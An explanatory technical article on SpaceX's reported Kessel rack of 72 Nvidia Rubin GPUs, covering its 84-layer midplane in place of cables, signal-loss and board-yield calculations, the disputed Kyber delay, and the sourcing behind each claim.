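# Kessel: SpaceX's 72-GPU Nvidia Rubin Rack for Orbital Data Centers

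## What Kessel is, and the standard Nvidia rack it changes

Kessel is the reported code name of a computer rack that SpaceX is developing to run artificial intelligence (AI) models on satellites and in data centers on the ground. A rack is the tall metal frame in which data centers mount their computers. Kessel would hold 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI, linked closely enough to work as one machine. The GPUs come from the chipmaker Nvidia, which already sells a standard rack with the same 72 processors, the Vera Rubin NVL72. SpaceX's version reportedly replaces the thousands of copper cables inside the standard rack with a single 84-layer circuit board.

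SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has merged with xAI, the AI company Musk founded, so it now also builds data centers. Its AI arm develops models on Nvidia chips and resells computing power to other firms, including Anthropic, according to *英伟达把超级计算机柜送上太空* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts the company's 2027 target for data centers on the ground at about 13 gigawatts of capacity, with 3.6 gigawatts already under construction. In orbit, SpaceX plans Starmind, a constellation of solar-powered computing satellites. Musk has promised a million of them eventually, according to a scornful article by Tangermann (2026), *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*. The first Starmind satellite design, AI1, carries about one rack of computing, so the rack's design largely determines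 the satellite's weight and its power and cooling needs.

### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything specific about Kessel comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells subscription research on chips and data centers. It described the rack in a post on X on the evening of November 10, 2026, U.S. time (the morning of November 11 in China). The fullest retelling is *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). According to that article, SpaceX plans to buy chip packages directly from Nvidia and choose its own suppliers for much of the surrounding hardware. The modules that hold the processors would plug into one side of a midplane, a circuit board in the middle of the machine, and the modules that hold the switches would plug into the other. The midplane is passive, meaning it carries signals but has no chips to process them. SemiAnalysis called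 the design a "mini Kyber", after Kyber, a larger ground rack that Nvidia plans to build around the same kind of board.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* followed on November 11 with the same core facts and credited them to SemiAnalysis. A day later, the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) published *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026), and the Russian site ServerNews published *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72*, both with more on costs and risks. The Cailian Press article relies on SemiAnalysis throughout, and ServerNews took its account from Tom's Hardware, so all these articles depend on a single source. Neither Cailian Press nor ServerNews includes any comment on Kessel from SpaceX or Nvidia.

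SemiAnalysis knows this hardware well. Its February article *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) described the standard rack board by board, and its figures for the rack's links match those Nvidia publishes. But Nvidia had presented that rack in detail in January, and suppliers and customers were already preparing for it. Kessel is much harder to check because it is an unannounced design at a single customer.

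SemiAnalysis's record on this kind of board is also disputed. In July 2026 it claimed that problems with the midplane had delayed Nvidia's Kyber rack to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covered the claim at the time. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed, as 财联社 noted in its report on Kessel. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, Nvidia in defending its schedule and SemiAnalysis in selling subscriptions, so the denial is weak evidence. Kyber's actual arrival date will be better evidence. SemiAnalysis was fairly cautious about Kessel, presenting the rack as work in progress and leaving open whether a smaller board would overcome the manufacturing problem.

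The companies' own statements are narrower. In early August 2026, Musk said that SpaceX would use only Nvidia GPUs and that a space-optimized version of the standard rack would fly the following year (Shilov, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs*). Later that month, *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026) covered the choice of Nvidia for the satellites, and *SpaceXAI to use Nvidia Vera CPUs for faster agentic AI at scale* (Hsiao, 2026) described a partnership extending from ground computing into orbit. On December 1, Nvidia announced that it and SpaceX are jointly designing Kyber Galaxy, a space version of the standard rack, and Musk endorsed it in the press release. According to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026), SpaceX will build it into its Starmind satellites. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* reports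 that it has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a cable-free layout, and that Nvidia plans to launch it in 2027.

SpaceX and Nvidia have both confirmed a cable-free machine with 72 Rubin GPUs for Starmind. The name Kessel, the 84-layer board, the direct purchase of chip packages and the use of the same design on the ground all depend on SemiAnalysis's reporting. Neither Musk nor Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who spoke for the project, mentioned Kessel in their statements for the release, and it is unclear whether Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same machine. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because Nvidia holds a stake in SpaceX through an early investment in xAI, as 凤凰网 notes, and the companies would have little reason to use a joint launch to publicize a design that, as reported, would reduce Nvidia's board sales.

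### Why one model needs many GPUs

Nvidia has counted GPUs in two ways. A Rubin GPU is a package containing two large pieces of computing silicon and eight stacks of fast memory. For most of 2025, Nvidia counted the pieces of silicon and called the rack the NVL144. In late December it went back to counting packages, Chu and colleagues explain, and the same rack became the NVL72. Reports on Kyber still differ, with IT之家 giving it 144 GPUs and 财联社 576. The two figures are consistent if Kyber has 144 packages, twice as many as Kessel, and each package has four pieces of computing silicon.

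Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, according to Nvidia. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers set during training, and the GPUs have to hold all of them. A model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, or the memory of seven GPUs. Answering questions takes more memory because the GPUs also store intermediate results for every text they are processing, and these grow with the length of the text. The 72 GPUs in a standard rack have about 20,700 gigabytes in total. The rack's CPUs add up to 1,500 gigabytes each of slower memory, where the GPUs can put data they don't need immediately.

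Dividing the model solves the memory problem, but the GPUs must then exchange data as they work. Engineers often split each layer's calculation across the GPUs, which must add their partial results together before the next layer can start. Many current models also use a "mixture of experts", in which a routing step sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to just a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, and nobody can tell in advance which ones the next token will need, so any GPU may have to send bursts of data to any other. If the links are too slow, the GPUs sit idle and every answer costs more.

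NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection for this traffic, gives each GPU in the standard rack 3.6 terabytes per second, or 1.8 in each direction. The ordinary network between racks gives each GPU 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second in each direction. A GPU can therefore exchange data nine times faster inside the rack than outside it, which helps explain why SpaceX would put a whole rack on one satellite instead of spreading the GPUs across several.

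### Trays, switches and power

The standard rack holds its electronics in flat modules that slide in like drawers. Eighteen of them are compute trays. Each tray has two main boards, and each board carries two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that feeds the GPUs data and coordinates their work. Each tray therefore has four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack. The front half of a compute tray contains the network cards, storage, power conversion and management electronics. The GPUs are at the back, next to the NVLink connectors.

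The other nine modules are switch trays. Each has four NVLink switch chips, 36 in the whole rack, which pass data from one GPU to another. Chu and colleagues report that each GPU has 36 NVLink ports, and each port connects to a different switch chip. A port carries 400 gigabits per second each way, and a switch chip handles 28.8 terabits per second, enough for 72 ports, one from each GPU. Data can therefore travel between any two GPUs through a single switch chip, and a GPU with a lot to send can use all 36 chips at once.

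Because the route is the same for every pair of GPUs, programmers can treat the rack as one large processor and ignore which GPUs are next to each other. When many GPUs have to add up their partial results, the switch chips can do part of the addition as the data passes through them. Nvidia says this can cut the traffic for such sums by up to half.

For the rack as a whole the bandwidth comes to:

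72 GPUs × 3.6 TB/s = 259.2 TB/s

Nvidia rounds the total bandwidth between the rack's GPUs to 260 terabytes per second. The switches give the same total. Thirty-six switch chips at 28.8 terabits per second together carry 1,036.8 terabits, or 129.6 terabytes, per second in each direction, which adds up to 259.2 terabytes per second.

The layout also limits the effect of losing a switch tray. Each GPU loses four of its 36 ports and keeps eight ninths of its bandwidth. Nvidia says the rack reroutes traffic around the missing tray, so technicians can replace it while the rest of the machine keeps running. A compute tray must go offline for maintenance, along with its four GPUs.

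Chu and colleagues put the rack's rated power at 180 to 220 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 140 for the preceding generation, Blackwell. The range depends on a software setting that lets each GPU draw up to 2,300 watts for top speed or limits it to 1,800 watts, which Nvidia considers the most efficient level. At the higher setting, the GPUs alone use 165.6 kilowatts, and the CPUs, switches, network cards and conversion losses account for most of the rest. The trays receive power at 50 volts, so a 220-kilowatt load draws 4,400 amperes, and the copper bar that carries this current needs its own liquid cooling. Liquid also cools everything in the compute trays, so they have no fans. Fans would not work in a vacuum because there is no air to move.

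A change to the rack could also matter on the ground, even if no satellite flies. At 220 kilowatts per rack, a tenth of the 13 gigawatts that SpaceX wants for 2027 would power about 5,900 racks, not counting cooling and other overheads. Nvidia already had the standard rack that Kessel would alter in production by the summer of 2026, with units running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

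### The cable cartridges

Copper cables connect every compute tray to every switch tray. The cables are packed into cartridges behind the trays, with connectors facing the trays. When a technician pushes a tray into the rack, the connectors on its back plug into the cartridges. Kessel would replace these cartridges.

The amount of copper in it follows from the bandwidth. An NVLink signal travels on a pair of conductors that carry equal and opposite voltages, and the receiver reads the difference between them, so that most interference cancels out. One pair carries 200 gigabits of data per second in each direction. (The raw signaling rate is 224 gigabits; the surplus goes to overhead such as error correction.) A GPU sends 1.8 terabytes per second, which is 14.4 terabits:

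14.4 Tb/s ÷ 0.2 Tb/s = 72 pairs per GPU

72 pairs × 72 GPUs = 5,184 pairs per rack

This agrees with Chu and colleagues, who count 72 pairs in each connector and about five thousand cables in the Blackwell rack. They say the number of cables is the same in Rubin. Each compute tray needs 288 pairs, and each switch tray needs 576.

Keeping the number unchanged took some ingenuity, because Rubin doubled the bandwidth. In the Blackwell rack each pair carried data one way only. In the Rubin rack both ends transmit at the same time over the same pair. The two signals add up on the wire, so the receiver at one end picks up its own outgoing signal, *a*, on top of the incoming signal, *b*. A circuit at each end makes an inverted copy of the outgoing signal and adds it in:

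(*a* + *b*) − *a* = *b*

The copy has to match very precisely, because if it comes slightly late, enough of the outgoing signal remains to break the link. Chip designers already used this method between neighboring pieces of silicon, over distances of less than five millimeters, and Nvidia has extended it to a meter or more of copper. The alternative was to increase the number of cables from about five thousand to ten thousand. But two-way signaling tolerates less signal loss than the old method did, whether the signal travels through a circuit board or a cable.

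Loss is also the main reason for using cables, because at these speeds a signal fades faster in a circuit board than in a cable. The insulating material between the board's copper layers absorbs some of the signal's energy, roughness in the copper wastes more, and each passage from one layer to another reflects a little of the signal back. Optical fiber would avoid the problem over such short distances, but it needs a device at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. These devices cost money, sometimes fail and draw power, which a passive copper cable does not. Chu and colleagues put an ordinary 800-gigabit optical module at 16 to 17 watts. Replacing the NVLink cables would take 2,592 such modules, 18 for each GPU and as many again at the switches. Together they would draw between 41 and 44 kilowatts, about a fifth of the rack's rated power. In the networks between racks,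 newer optics that sit beside the switch chip use around 70 percent less power than such modules.

Copper cables take up space and make assembly harder. Chu and colleagues write that fitting so many into the Blackwell rack brought "non-trivial reliability failure modes at scale". The cables inside Blackwell's compute trays, which are separate from the cartridges, illustrate how such failures can start. Workers could easily scratch them or damage their ends while fitting them into a crowded tray, so they had to work slowly, and each cable added a possible point of failure. Cartridges are also awkward to service. A faulty tray slides out, but the cartridges sit behind the trays, and replacing one because of a faulty pair means unplugging working GPUs.

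Nvidia has already removed the cables inside the compute tray. In the Rubin version, a small upright circuit board, also a midplane, connects the modules at the front to the GPU boards at the back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the change had cut the assembly of a tray from two hours to five minutes. Kessel would apply the same idea to the links between trays, which is much harder. The tray's midplane carries 64 gigabits per second per lane in each direction, with separate pairs for the two directions. NVLink runs more than three times as fast and sends both directions over the same pair. If Kessel keeps the standard rack's full bandwidth and signaling method, all 5,184 pairs have to run through its one midplane.

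The table sets the reported design beside the standard rack.

| | Standard rack | Kessel, according to SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs | The same |
| Compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 9 |
| Links between trays | Copper cable cartridges | One passive 84-layer midplane |
| Position of the trays | In a single stack, with the cartridges behind | Back to back, on either side of the midplane |
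| Supply | Nvidia provides finished compute boards | Nvidia provides chip packages; SpaceX buys more of the other parts itself |
| Intended use | Data centers on the ground | Data centers on the ground and in orbit |

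## The 84-layer circuit board that replaces the cables

Kessel's midplane replaces the cable cartridges with copper tracks inside a circuit board. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, points out that blade servers have had midplanes for many years, though their makers usually had to cut openings in the board for air, which left less room for wiring. A liquid-cooled machine doesn't need these openings. Kessel's difficulty is the amount of data, because its board may have to carry all 5,184 of the standard rack's NVLink pairs.

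SpaceX has published nothing about the board's wiring. But the standard rack uses the same chips, and SemiAnalysis has described Kyber's midplane in some detail, so we can work out much of what Kessel's board has to do.

### From the GPU to the switch chip

A signal starts as a small voltage between two contacts under the GPU. A pair of copper tracks in the compute tray's board carries it to a connector at the back edge of the tray. The connector mates with pins on the midplane, and from a pin the signal enters a plated hole, a narrow copper-lined shaft that runs through the layers. It leaves the shaft at an inner layer and travels along that layer until it is behind the correct switch tray. A second plated hole leads to a connector on the other side, and the switch tray's board carries the signal to the switch chip. Data from the switch chip travels back along the same pair at the same time.

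The midplane is passive, so nothing amplifies the signal along the way. The switch chip has to detect the signal after it has weakened across two connectors and three circuit boards. In the standard rack, the middle of this route is a cable, which loses less signal over the same distance.

A midplane may not eliminate every cable. SemiAnalysis explained in March 2026 that each Kyber switch module uses short copper cables between the midplane connectors and the switch chips, because the distance is too long for tracks in a board. Nvidia set the chips farther back to make room for these cables, and has considered attaching the cables directly to the chip packages to reduce signal loss further. In the standard rack's switch tray, by contrast, all NVLink signals run through the board, and the only cable is a slower management link, according to Chu and colleagues. Kessel reportedly has the same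 number of switch trays as the standard rack, so its trays may also work without NVLink cables if the distances are similar.

### Why the board needs so many layers

Every GPU has two pairs to each switch chip. With four GPUs in a compute tray and four chips in a switch tray, each compute tray needs 32 pairs to each switch tray:

18 compute trays × 9 switch trays × 32 pairs = 5,184 pairs

Such a pattern can't be drawn on a flat sheet without crossings. Even connecting each of three points to each of three others forces two lines to cross, as in the puzzle of connecting three houses to water, gas and electricity. Two tracks that cross on the same layer of a circuit board would short out, so one has to move to another layer.

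About half the layers carry no data at all. Board designers put each signal layer between two sheets of copper at zero volts, called ground layers. These give the current a return path and keep the electric field of one layer's signals away from the next. They also hold the impedance steady, meaning the ratio of voltage to current that a signal meets as it travels. If an 84-layer board simply alternates signal and ground layers, it has about 41 signal layers:

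5,184 pairs ÷ 41 layers ≈ 126 pairs per layer

The connectors limit how many pairs of tracks fit on each layer. Each pair needs two pins on the compute side and two on the switch side, 20,736 in all, plus pins for ground. Each pin sits in a plated hole, which takes up space on every layer it passes through, even where it connects to nothing. The gap between two rows of holes may be wide enough for only one pair of tracks, so the next pair that needs the same gap has to use a different layer.

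Such a board needs densely packed connectors, as in the Kyber prototype that Nvidia exhibited in 2025. Lockwood, whose website documents supercomputer hardware, examined the prototype and counted 72 connector housings on the compute side of one midplane. Each has 152 pins, for a total of nearly 11,000. Kessel would need at least 10,368 signal pins per side.

The length of the tracks depends on how the trays are oriented. If compute trays stand upright and switch trays lie flat, every compute tray crosses behind every switch tray, and the tracks can be short. In *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 describes Kyber's trays as meeting at 90 degrees, which would explain why Nvidia calls the board an "orthogonal backplane". But in the prototype that Lockwood saw, the trays stood upright on both sides, and he expected that to require complicated routing.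 The reports on Kessel say only that the trays are back to back. If they are parallel, some tracks have to run nearly the full length of the board to connect a compute tray at one end to a switch tray at the other.

### Why fast signals fade

Signal loss rises with frequency, and engineers measure it in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. An NVLink pair carries a raw 224 gigabits per second each way. The usual coding at this speed puts two bits in each symbol, so the voltage can swing back and forth 56 billion times a second (56 gigahertz).

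Some of the loss occurs in the insulation. The signal travels as an electromagnetic wave, and its field extends into the resin and glass cloth around the copper, which absorb part of the energy as heat. Two properties of the material determine how much. The dielectric constant, Dk, describes how strongly the material responds to an electric field, and the dissipation factor, Df, describes how much of the field's energy turns into heat. For a frequency *f* and the speed of light *c*:

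loss in dB per meter ≈ 27.3 × (*f* ÷ *c*) × √Dk × Df

A dielectric constant (Dk) of 3 and a dissipation factor (Df) of 0.002 are reasonable values for a very-low-loss laminate. At 56 gigahertz, a laminate with these values loses 17.7 dB per meter, which leaves 13 percent of the signal power after half a meter of track, before any other losses. Halving the dissipation factor would leave 36 percent over the same distance.

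The copper also causes loss. At high frequencies, current crowds toward the surface of a conductor, and at 56 gigahertz most of it flows in the outer 0.3 micrometers. Copper foil has a slightly rough surface, which helps the resin grip it, and the bumps can be several times taller than the depth of that layer. The current follows the bumps, so it travels farther and meets more resistance. Chu and colleagues report that this is why Nvidia moved to a smoother grade of foil for the signal layers of the Rubin boards.

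The impedance changes where the signal turns at a plated hole, so part of the wave reflects back. A hole that continues below the layer where the signal leaves it causes more trouble. Part of the signal travels down the unused end, called a stub, reflects off the end and returns out of step with the rest. At 56 gigahertz, the wave is about 3.1 millimeters long in a material with a Dk of 3. A stub a quarter of that length, 0.8 millimeters, sends the reflection back exactly out of step and cancels much of the signal. Boards of this type are several millimeters thick, so manufacturers have to remove the stubs.

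Reflections are especially harmful in NVLink because both ends transmit at once. Suppose an incoming signal has lost 20 dB, which leaves a tenth of its original voltage. If a badly made hole near the receiver reflects 5 percent of the outgoing voltage, the echo is half as large as the incoming signal. The circuit that subtracts the outgoing signal then has to remove the delayed echo too. Tracks that run too close together add further interference.

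### M10 laminate

Laminate grades are named after Panasonic's Megtron product line. Chu and colleagues explain that an M7 laminate from any manufacturer should match the Dk and Df of Megtron 7. Higher grades have lower Dk and Df, so M10 should lose less of the signal per centimeter than the M9 in Kyber's board, though the reports on Kessel don't give M10's properties.

IT之家 relays SemiAnalysis's view that fewer layers make Kessel's board easier to manufacture but require the better material. The article doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that each layer has to hold more tracks. The tracks become narrower or closer together, which increases resistance and interference, and a better insulator partly offsets this.

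Much of the gain in recent grades comes from the cloth that reinforces the resin. According to an article on longform.social, a weaker source than the trade press, M10 currently uses quartz cloth, but manufacturers might switch to a type of glass cloth for mass production. Quartz has a lower dielectric constant than glass, is stronger, and expands less when heated. But Chu and colleagues write that it costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is much harder to process, so more boards fail. Nvidia at first chose quartz for the small midplane inside the standard rack's compute trays, but by February 2026 it was looking into going back to glass. According to 龙, Kyber's M9 board also combines quartz cloth with PTFE, the polymer in nonstick pans. If so, quartz isn't what distinguishes M10 from M9.

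ServerNews and 财联社 both expect M10 to raise the cost of materials, but neither gives a price. The total cost also depends on how many boards are scrapped, so a laminate that is harder to drill adds more than its price per sheet.

### How manufacturers build such a board

Production begins with thin sheets of laminate that have copper on both faces. An 84-layer board takes about 42 of them. The manufacturer etches away the unwanted copper to leave the tracks, and cameras inspect each sheet at this stage, when a bad one costs little.

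Workers then laminate the sheets by stacking them with partly cured resin between them and pressing the stack under heat and vacuum until the resin hardens. Each sheet stretches or shrinks slightly, by an amount that depends on its copper pattern. On a board one meter long, a difference of 0.01 percent moves the far end of a layer by 100 micrometers. James puts the spacing between tracks in Kyber's board at 25 micrometers or less. The layers have to line up well enough for a drill to hit a small copper target on each layer it is meant to connect without touching copper on the others.

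Drilling gets harder as the board gets thicker. In a board 8 millimeters thick, a hole a quarter of a millimeter wide is 32 times as deep as it is wide. The bit can bend off course, and quartz wears it down. The manufacturer then has to plate the wall of the hole with copper, using a liquid that hardly circulates in such a narrow hole, so the plating tends to be thinnest in the middle. Resin expands more than copper when the board warms up, so a thin spot can crack, sometimes after the board has passed its tests.

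To remove the stubs, the manufacturer drills back into the hole from the far side with a wider bit, cutting out the unused copper. The bit has to stop within a fraction of a millimeter of the right depth, because stopping too early leaves a stub and going too far cuts the connection. Finally, the manufacturer tests every pair for breaks and short circuits and checks that its impedance is within tolerance, which James gives as 5 percent for Kyber. A fault on an inner layer is practically impossible to repair.

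Kyber's board reportedly consists of three 26-layer sections, which the manufacturer makes separately and then presses together. Each section is thinner than the full board, so its holes are shallower. Holes for the front connectors can also end in the front section, leaving the space behind them free for the rear connectors. However, this method adds another pressing step, and the manufacturer has to align the finished sections again.

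### How one bad layer ruins a board

Ordinary boards have far fewer layers. *Why AI GPUs Require 30+ Layer HDI PCBs* (Wu, 2026), a blog post for the board maker NextPCB, lists 6 to 8 for a desktop computer, 10 to 14 for a high-end server and 20 to 24 for the board that carries Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. ServerNews puts current high-end server boards at 15 to 20. Large boards that connect modules had reached 30 or more layers by the time cables began to replace them, according to Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age*.

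Eighty-four layers may not be a record, though. I-Connect007, a circuit board trade publication, reports up to 104 layers for the midplane and network boards in Rubin systems. That figure may describe an early version of the compute tray, because it covers boards for an extra processor, the CPX, that Nvidia has since moved to a separate rack. Published layer counts are also unreliable. I-Connect007 gives 24 layers for the standard rack's switch board, while Chu and colleagues give 32.

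ServerNews notes that a defect in one layer can make the whole board useless. A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose each layer succeeds with the same probability, *p*, and that defects in different layers are independent. A board with *n* layers is good only if every layer is good:

share of good boards = *p*ⁿ

The success rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| Layers | Good boards if each layer succeeds 99% of the time | Good boards if each layer succeeds 99.5% of the time |
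|---|---|---|
| 20 (high-end server board) | 82% | 90% |
| 78 (Kyber, according to trade analyses) | 46% | 68% |
| 84 (Kessel) | 43% | 66% |
| 156 (Kyber, according to SemiAnalysis) | 21% | 46% |

At a 99 percent success rate per layer, the manufacturer has to start 2.3 boards for every good 84-layer board and 4.8 for every good 156-layer one. Halving the failure rate per layer to 0.5 percent raises the share of good 84-layer boards from 43 to 66 percent.

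A board's size also affects its chance of being made without defects. 财联社 describes Kessel as an attempt to keep the midplane but shrink the board. If defects are scattered evenly and a full-size layer has a 99 percent chance of being free of them, a layer with half the area has a 99.5 percent chance. An 84-layer board half the size of Kyber's would then have a 66 percent chance of being free of defects, compared with 21 percent for a full-size, 156-layer board. SpaceX hasn't disclosed the size of Kessel's board, and packing the same wiring into less space would cause additional defects.

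Real production differs from this model in ways that mostly help the manufacturer. Defects tend to cluster, so a few very bad boards may account for many of them. Inspection catches many faults before lamination. Building the board in separate sections also helps, because the manufacturer can test them and join only the good ones. If 99 percent of layers are good, 77 percent of 26-layer sections are good. The manufacturer then has to make about 3.9 sections per finished 78-layer board, assuming the joining always works, compared with about 6.6 without the test. But drilling and plating affect the whole stack, so a failure in those late steps wastes all the earlier work.

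### Kyber's midplane and its reported delay

Nvidia first showed Kyber in March 2025 at GTC, its annual conference. That prototype was rated at 600 kilowatts and had 72 compute modules in four groups. Each group had a passive midplane that, according to Lockwood's notes, "eliminates two miles of copper cabling". The design had changed by GTC 2026. SemiAnalysis described 36 compute modules in two groups, with four Rubin Ultra GPUs in each module, or 144 in total. Behind them are twelve switch modules with six chips each. *Kyber Rack*, from the German technology site heise, lists the levels from front to back as a processor board, a midplane and a backplane. Lockwood describes the rearmost part as a large switch tray that also contains the cabling.

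Each group of compute modules has its own midplane, so each midplane serves 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis gives 72 pairs per GPU, the same as in the standard rack, for a total of 5,184 pairs per midplane. Counting from the switch side gives the same total, with 12 modules, three connectors per module for each midplane, and 144 pairs in use per connector. One Kyber midplane therefore does the same job as Kessel's board would at full bandwidth, which makes Kessel equivalent to half a Kyber in this respect.

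James writes that a cabled version of Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables. The whole rack has 10,368 pairs, so that figure probably includes both conductors of each pair separately or is based on one-way signaling. 龙 adds that cables would increase the weight by more than 30 percent.

On July 5, 2026, less than four months after Jensen Huang held up the board on stage at GTC, SemiAnalysis claimed that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* notes that CNBC picked up the story. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Nvidia had canceled a stopgap, the NVL72x2, which would have joined two standard racks back to back with copper links. Cloud companies had objected to its unusual layout and the extra work of running it. SemiAnalysis further claimed that Nvidia had dropped the version of Rubin Ultra with four computing chips per package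 and kept the one with two, which has about half the performance. If that is right, 财联社's November figure of 576 GPUs for Kyber is out of date, and the same way of counting now gives 288.

Nvidia answered the next day with one sentence: "Our roadmap is intact." James asked for details, got none, and pointed out that the statement could refer to the original schedule or to one Nvidia had already revised. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) cites supplier sources in Taiwan who thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans or market position. According to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026), Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines in mid-July but didn't address the reported Kyber delay.

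The November report on Kessel by 财联社 gave no new date from Nvidia. Nvidia's sentence doesn't mention Kyber or a year, so it doesn't directly contradict a delay to 2028. Huang's promise was about the standard rack, which has no large midplane. Neither statement covers whether anyone can make the board in quantity, which is what matters for Kessel.

The NVL72x2's failure is less relevant to SpaceX because SpaceX can arrange its own data centers to suit the rack, while Nvidia had to persuade customers to accept a machine that needs access from both sides.

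### 78 layers or 156

The 78-layer figure comes from trade analyses of the board that Huang showed in March 2026, and both James and 龙 repeat it. IT之家, ServerNews and 财联社 give 156 layers in their reports on SemiAnalysis's November post. None of the five articles mentions both figures. Since 156 is exactly twice 78, a simple error seems unlikely.

The 156-layer figure may be a total for the whole rack, since Kyber has two midplanes and two 78-layer boards make 156. If so, Kessel's board would have six more layers than a Kyber midplane for the same 5,184 pairs. Wiring density would also be similar, at roughly 126 pairs per signal layer in Kessel and 136 in Kyber. Kessel's board would then be no easier to make than the one that reportedly delayed Kyber, unless its layout is simpler or M10 allows more tolerance.

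Alternatively, Nvidia may have changed the board. SemiAnalysis wrote in March that the Rubin Ultra version would differ from the prototypes, and a later design could have a stack twice as thick, perhaps to put the wiring for all 144 GPUs on a single board. This explanation is somewhat more likely because SemiAnalysis, the source of the 156-layer figure, also argues that Kessel gains from having fewer layers, which would make sense only if all 156 layers were in one board. But it depends on a redesign that Nvidia hasn't announced. Until Nvidia or a board manufacturer publishes a layer count, the claim that Kessel nearly halves the number of layers remains uncertain.

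### Whether the board is worth it

A midplane makes the rack easier to put together because no one has to route thousands of cables. The manufacturer forms all the connections in one automated process, and every board has the same wiring. Trays on both sides share one board, so the machine needs no separate space for cartridges. A rigid board also has no loose cables to shake during a launch.

But relying on one large part is risky. A passive board has no chips that can burn out, so most failures in service would start at a contact or a plated hole. Lockwood worries about bent pins, which are a danger whenever someone pushes a tray into a connector with thousands of contacts nearby. A single broken pair would reduce one GPU's bandwidth by a seventy-second, if the system can work around it. A damaged connector could cut off a GPU completely. Either repair requires removing all 27 trays to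 replace the board, so a fault that affects one GPU shuts down all 72. The standard rack divides its cables among several cartridges, and replacing one disturbs less of the machine.

ServerNews concludes that the project makes financial sense only if SpaceX saves enough by buying its own parts and leaving out the cables to cover the price of the board. Those savings must also cover defective boards, so each board made can cost at most 43 percent of what SpaceX saves per rack if 43 percent of boards are good, or 66 percent if 66 percent are good. If the board proves too hard to make, SpaceX could keep using the cable cartridges on the ground.

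## Fitting 72 GPUs into nine rack units

Kessel has been described as a horizontal unit nine rack units (9U) high, which is 0.40 meters at 44.45 millimeters per unit. The standard rack has 48 units and is about 2.13 meters high, 5.3 times as much. A 9U machine would be much easier to build into a satellite, but the figure has no clear source and deserves less trust than the report of an 84-layer board, which comes from a named firm.

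### Where the figure comes from

SemiAnalysis is not an obvious source for the nine-rack-unit figure. Its post, as relayed by IT之家 and ServerNews, gives the number of trays and places them back to back, but includes no dimensions. SemiAnalysis calls Kessel smaller than Kyber, but by that it means fewer GPUs working as one machine.

The most likely alternatives are two forecasts from the same week. Jeff Pu, an analyst at the brokerage GF Securities, published a note on Kessel on November 10, and FUNDA, a research newsletter, reported that SpaceX had ordered racks for orbit. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) is the fullest account of both. It covers the number of racks, their power, liquid cooling and production schedule, but mentions neither 9U nor a horizontal shape. An earlier article on the order, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks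 for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026), doesn't give a size either. Pu or FUNDA may still have mentioned the height in a passage EconoTimes left out, since both were writing about satellites, where height matters.

The 9U height is best treated as a rumor for now. Even if it is right, Kessel's volume is unknown because its width and depth aren't public. A 9U machine as wide and deep as the standard rack would have 19 percent of that rack's volume, or 38 percent if it were twice as wide.

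### What takes up the space in the standard rack

The standard rack's 18 compute trays and nine switch trays are each one unit high, so they take up 27 of the 48 units. The other 21 hold power shelves, small switches for managing the rack, and blank panels. Three more parts run down the rack behind the trays: the copper busbar that distributes the current, the manifolds (pipes that carry coolant to and from each tray), and the cable cartridges.

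A satellite could do without some of this. The midplane replaces the cartridges, and the blank panels can be left out. A ground rack's frame has to stand on a floor and let technicians slide heavy trays in and out, but in orbit the satellite's own structure can hold the trays.

The power shelves turn the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts. Solar panels already produce direct current, so a satellite doesn't need that step, but it does need converters to bring the panels' voltage to the level the trays use. Nvidia also gave the Rubin rack 20 times more energy storage to keep its power steady, because demand rises and falls by thousands of watts when the GPUs start and stop work together. A satellite's batteries could provide that storage instead. SpaceX can therefore move much of the power equipment out of the rack, but the satellite must still carry most of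 that equipment's weight.

The busbar and manifolds have to stay, though both would be shorter.

The trays alone take up 27 of the original rack's 48 units, or 56 percent of its volume. To get down to a third or less, SpaceX would have to shrink the trays.

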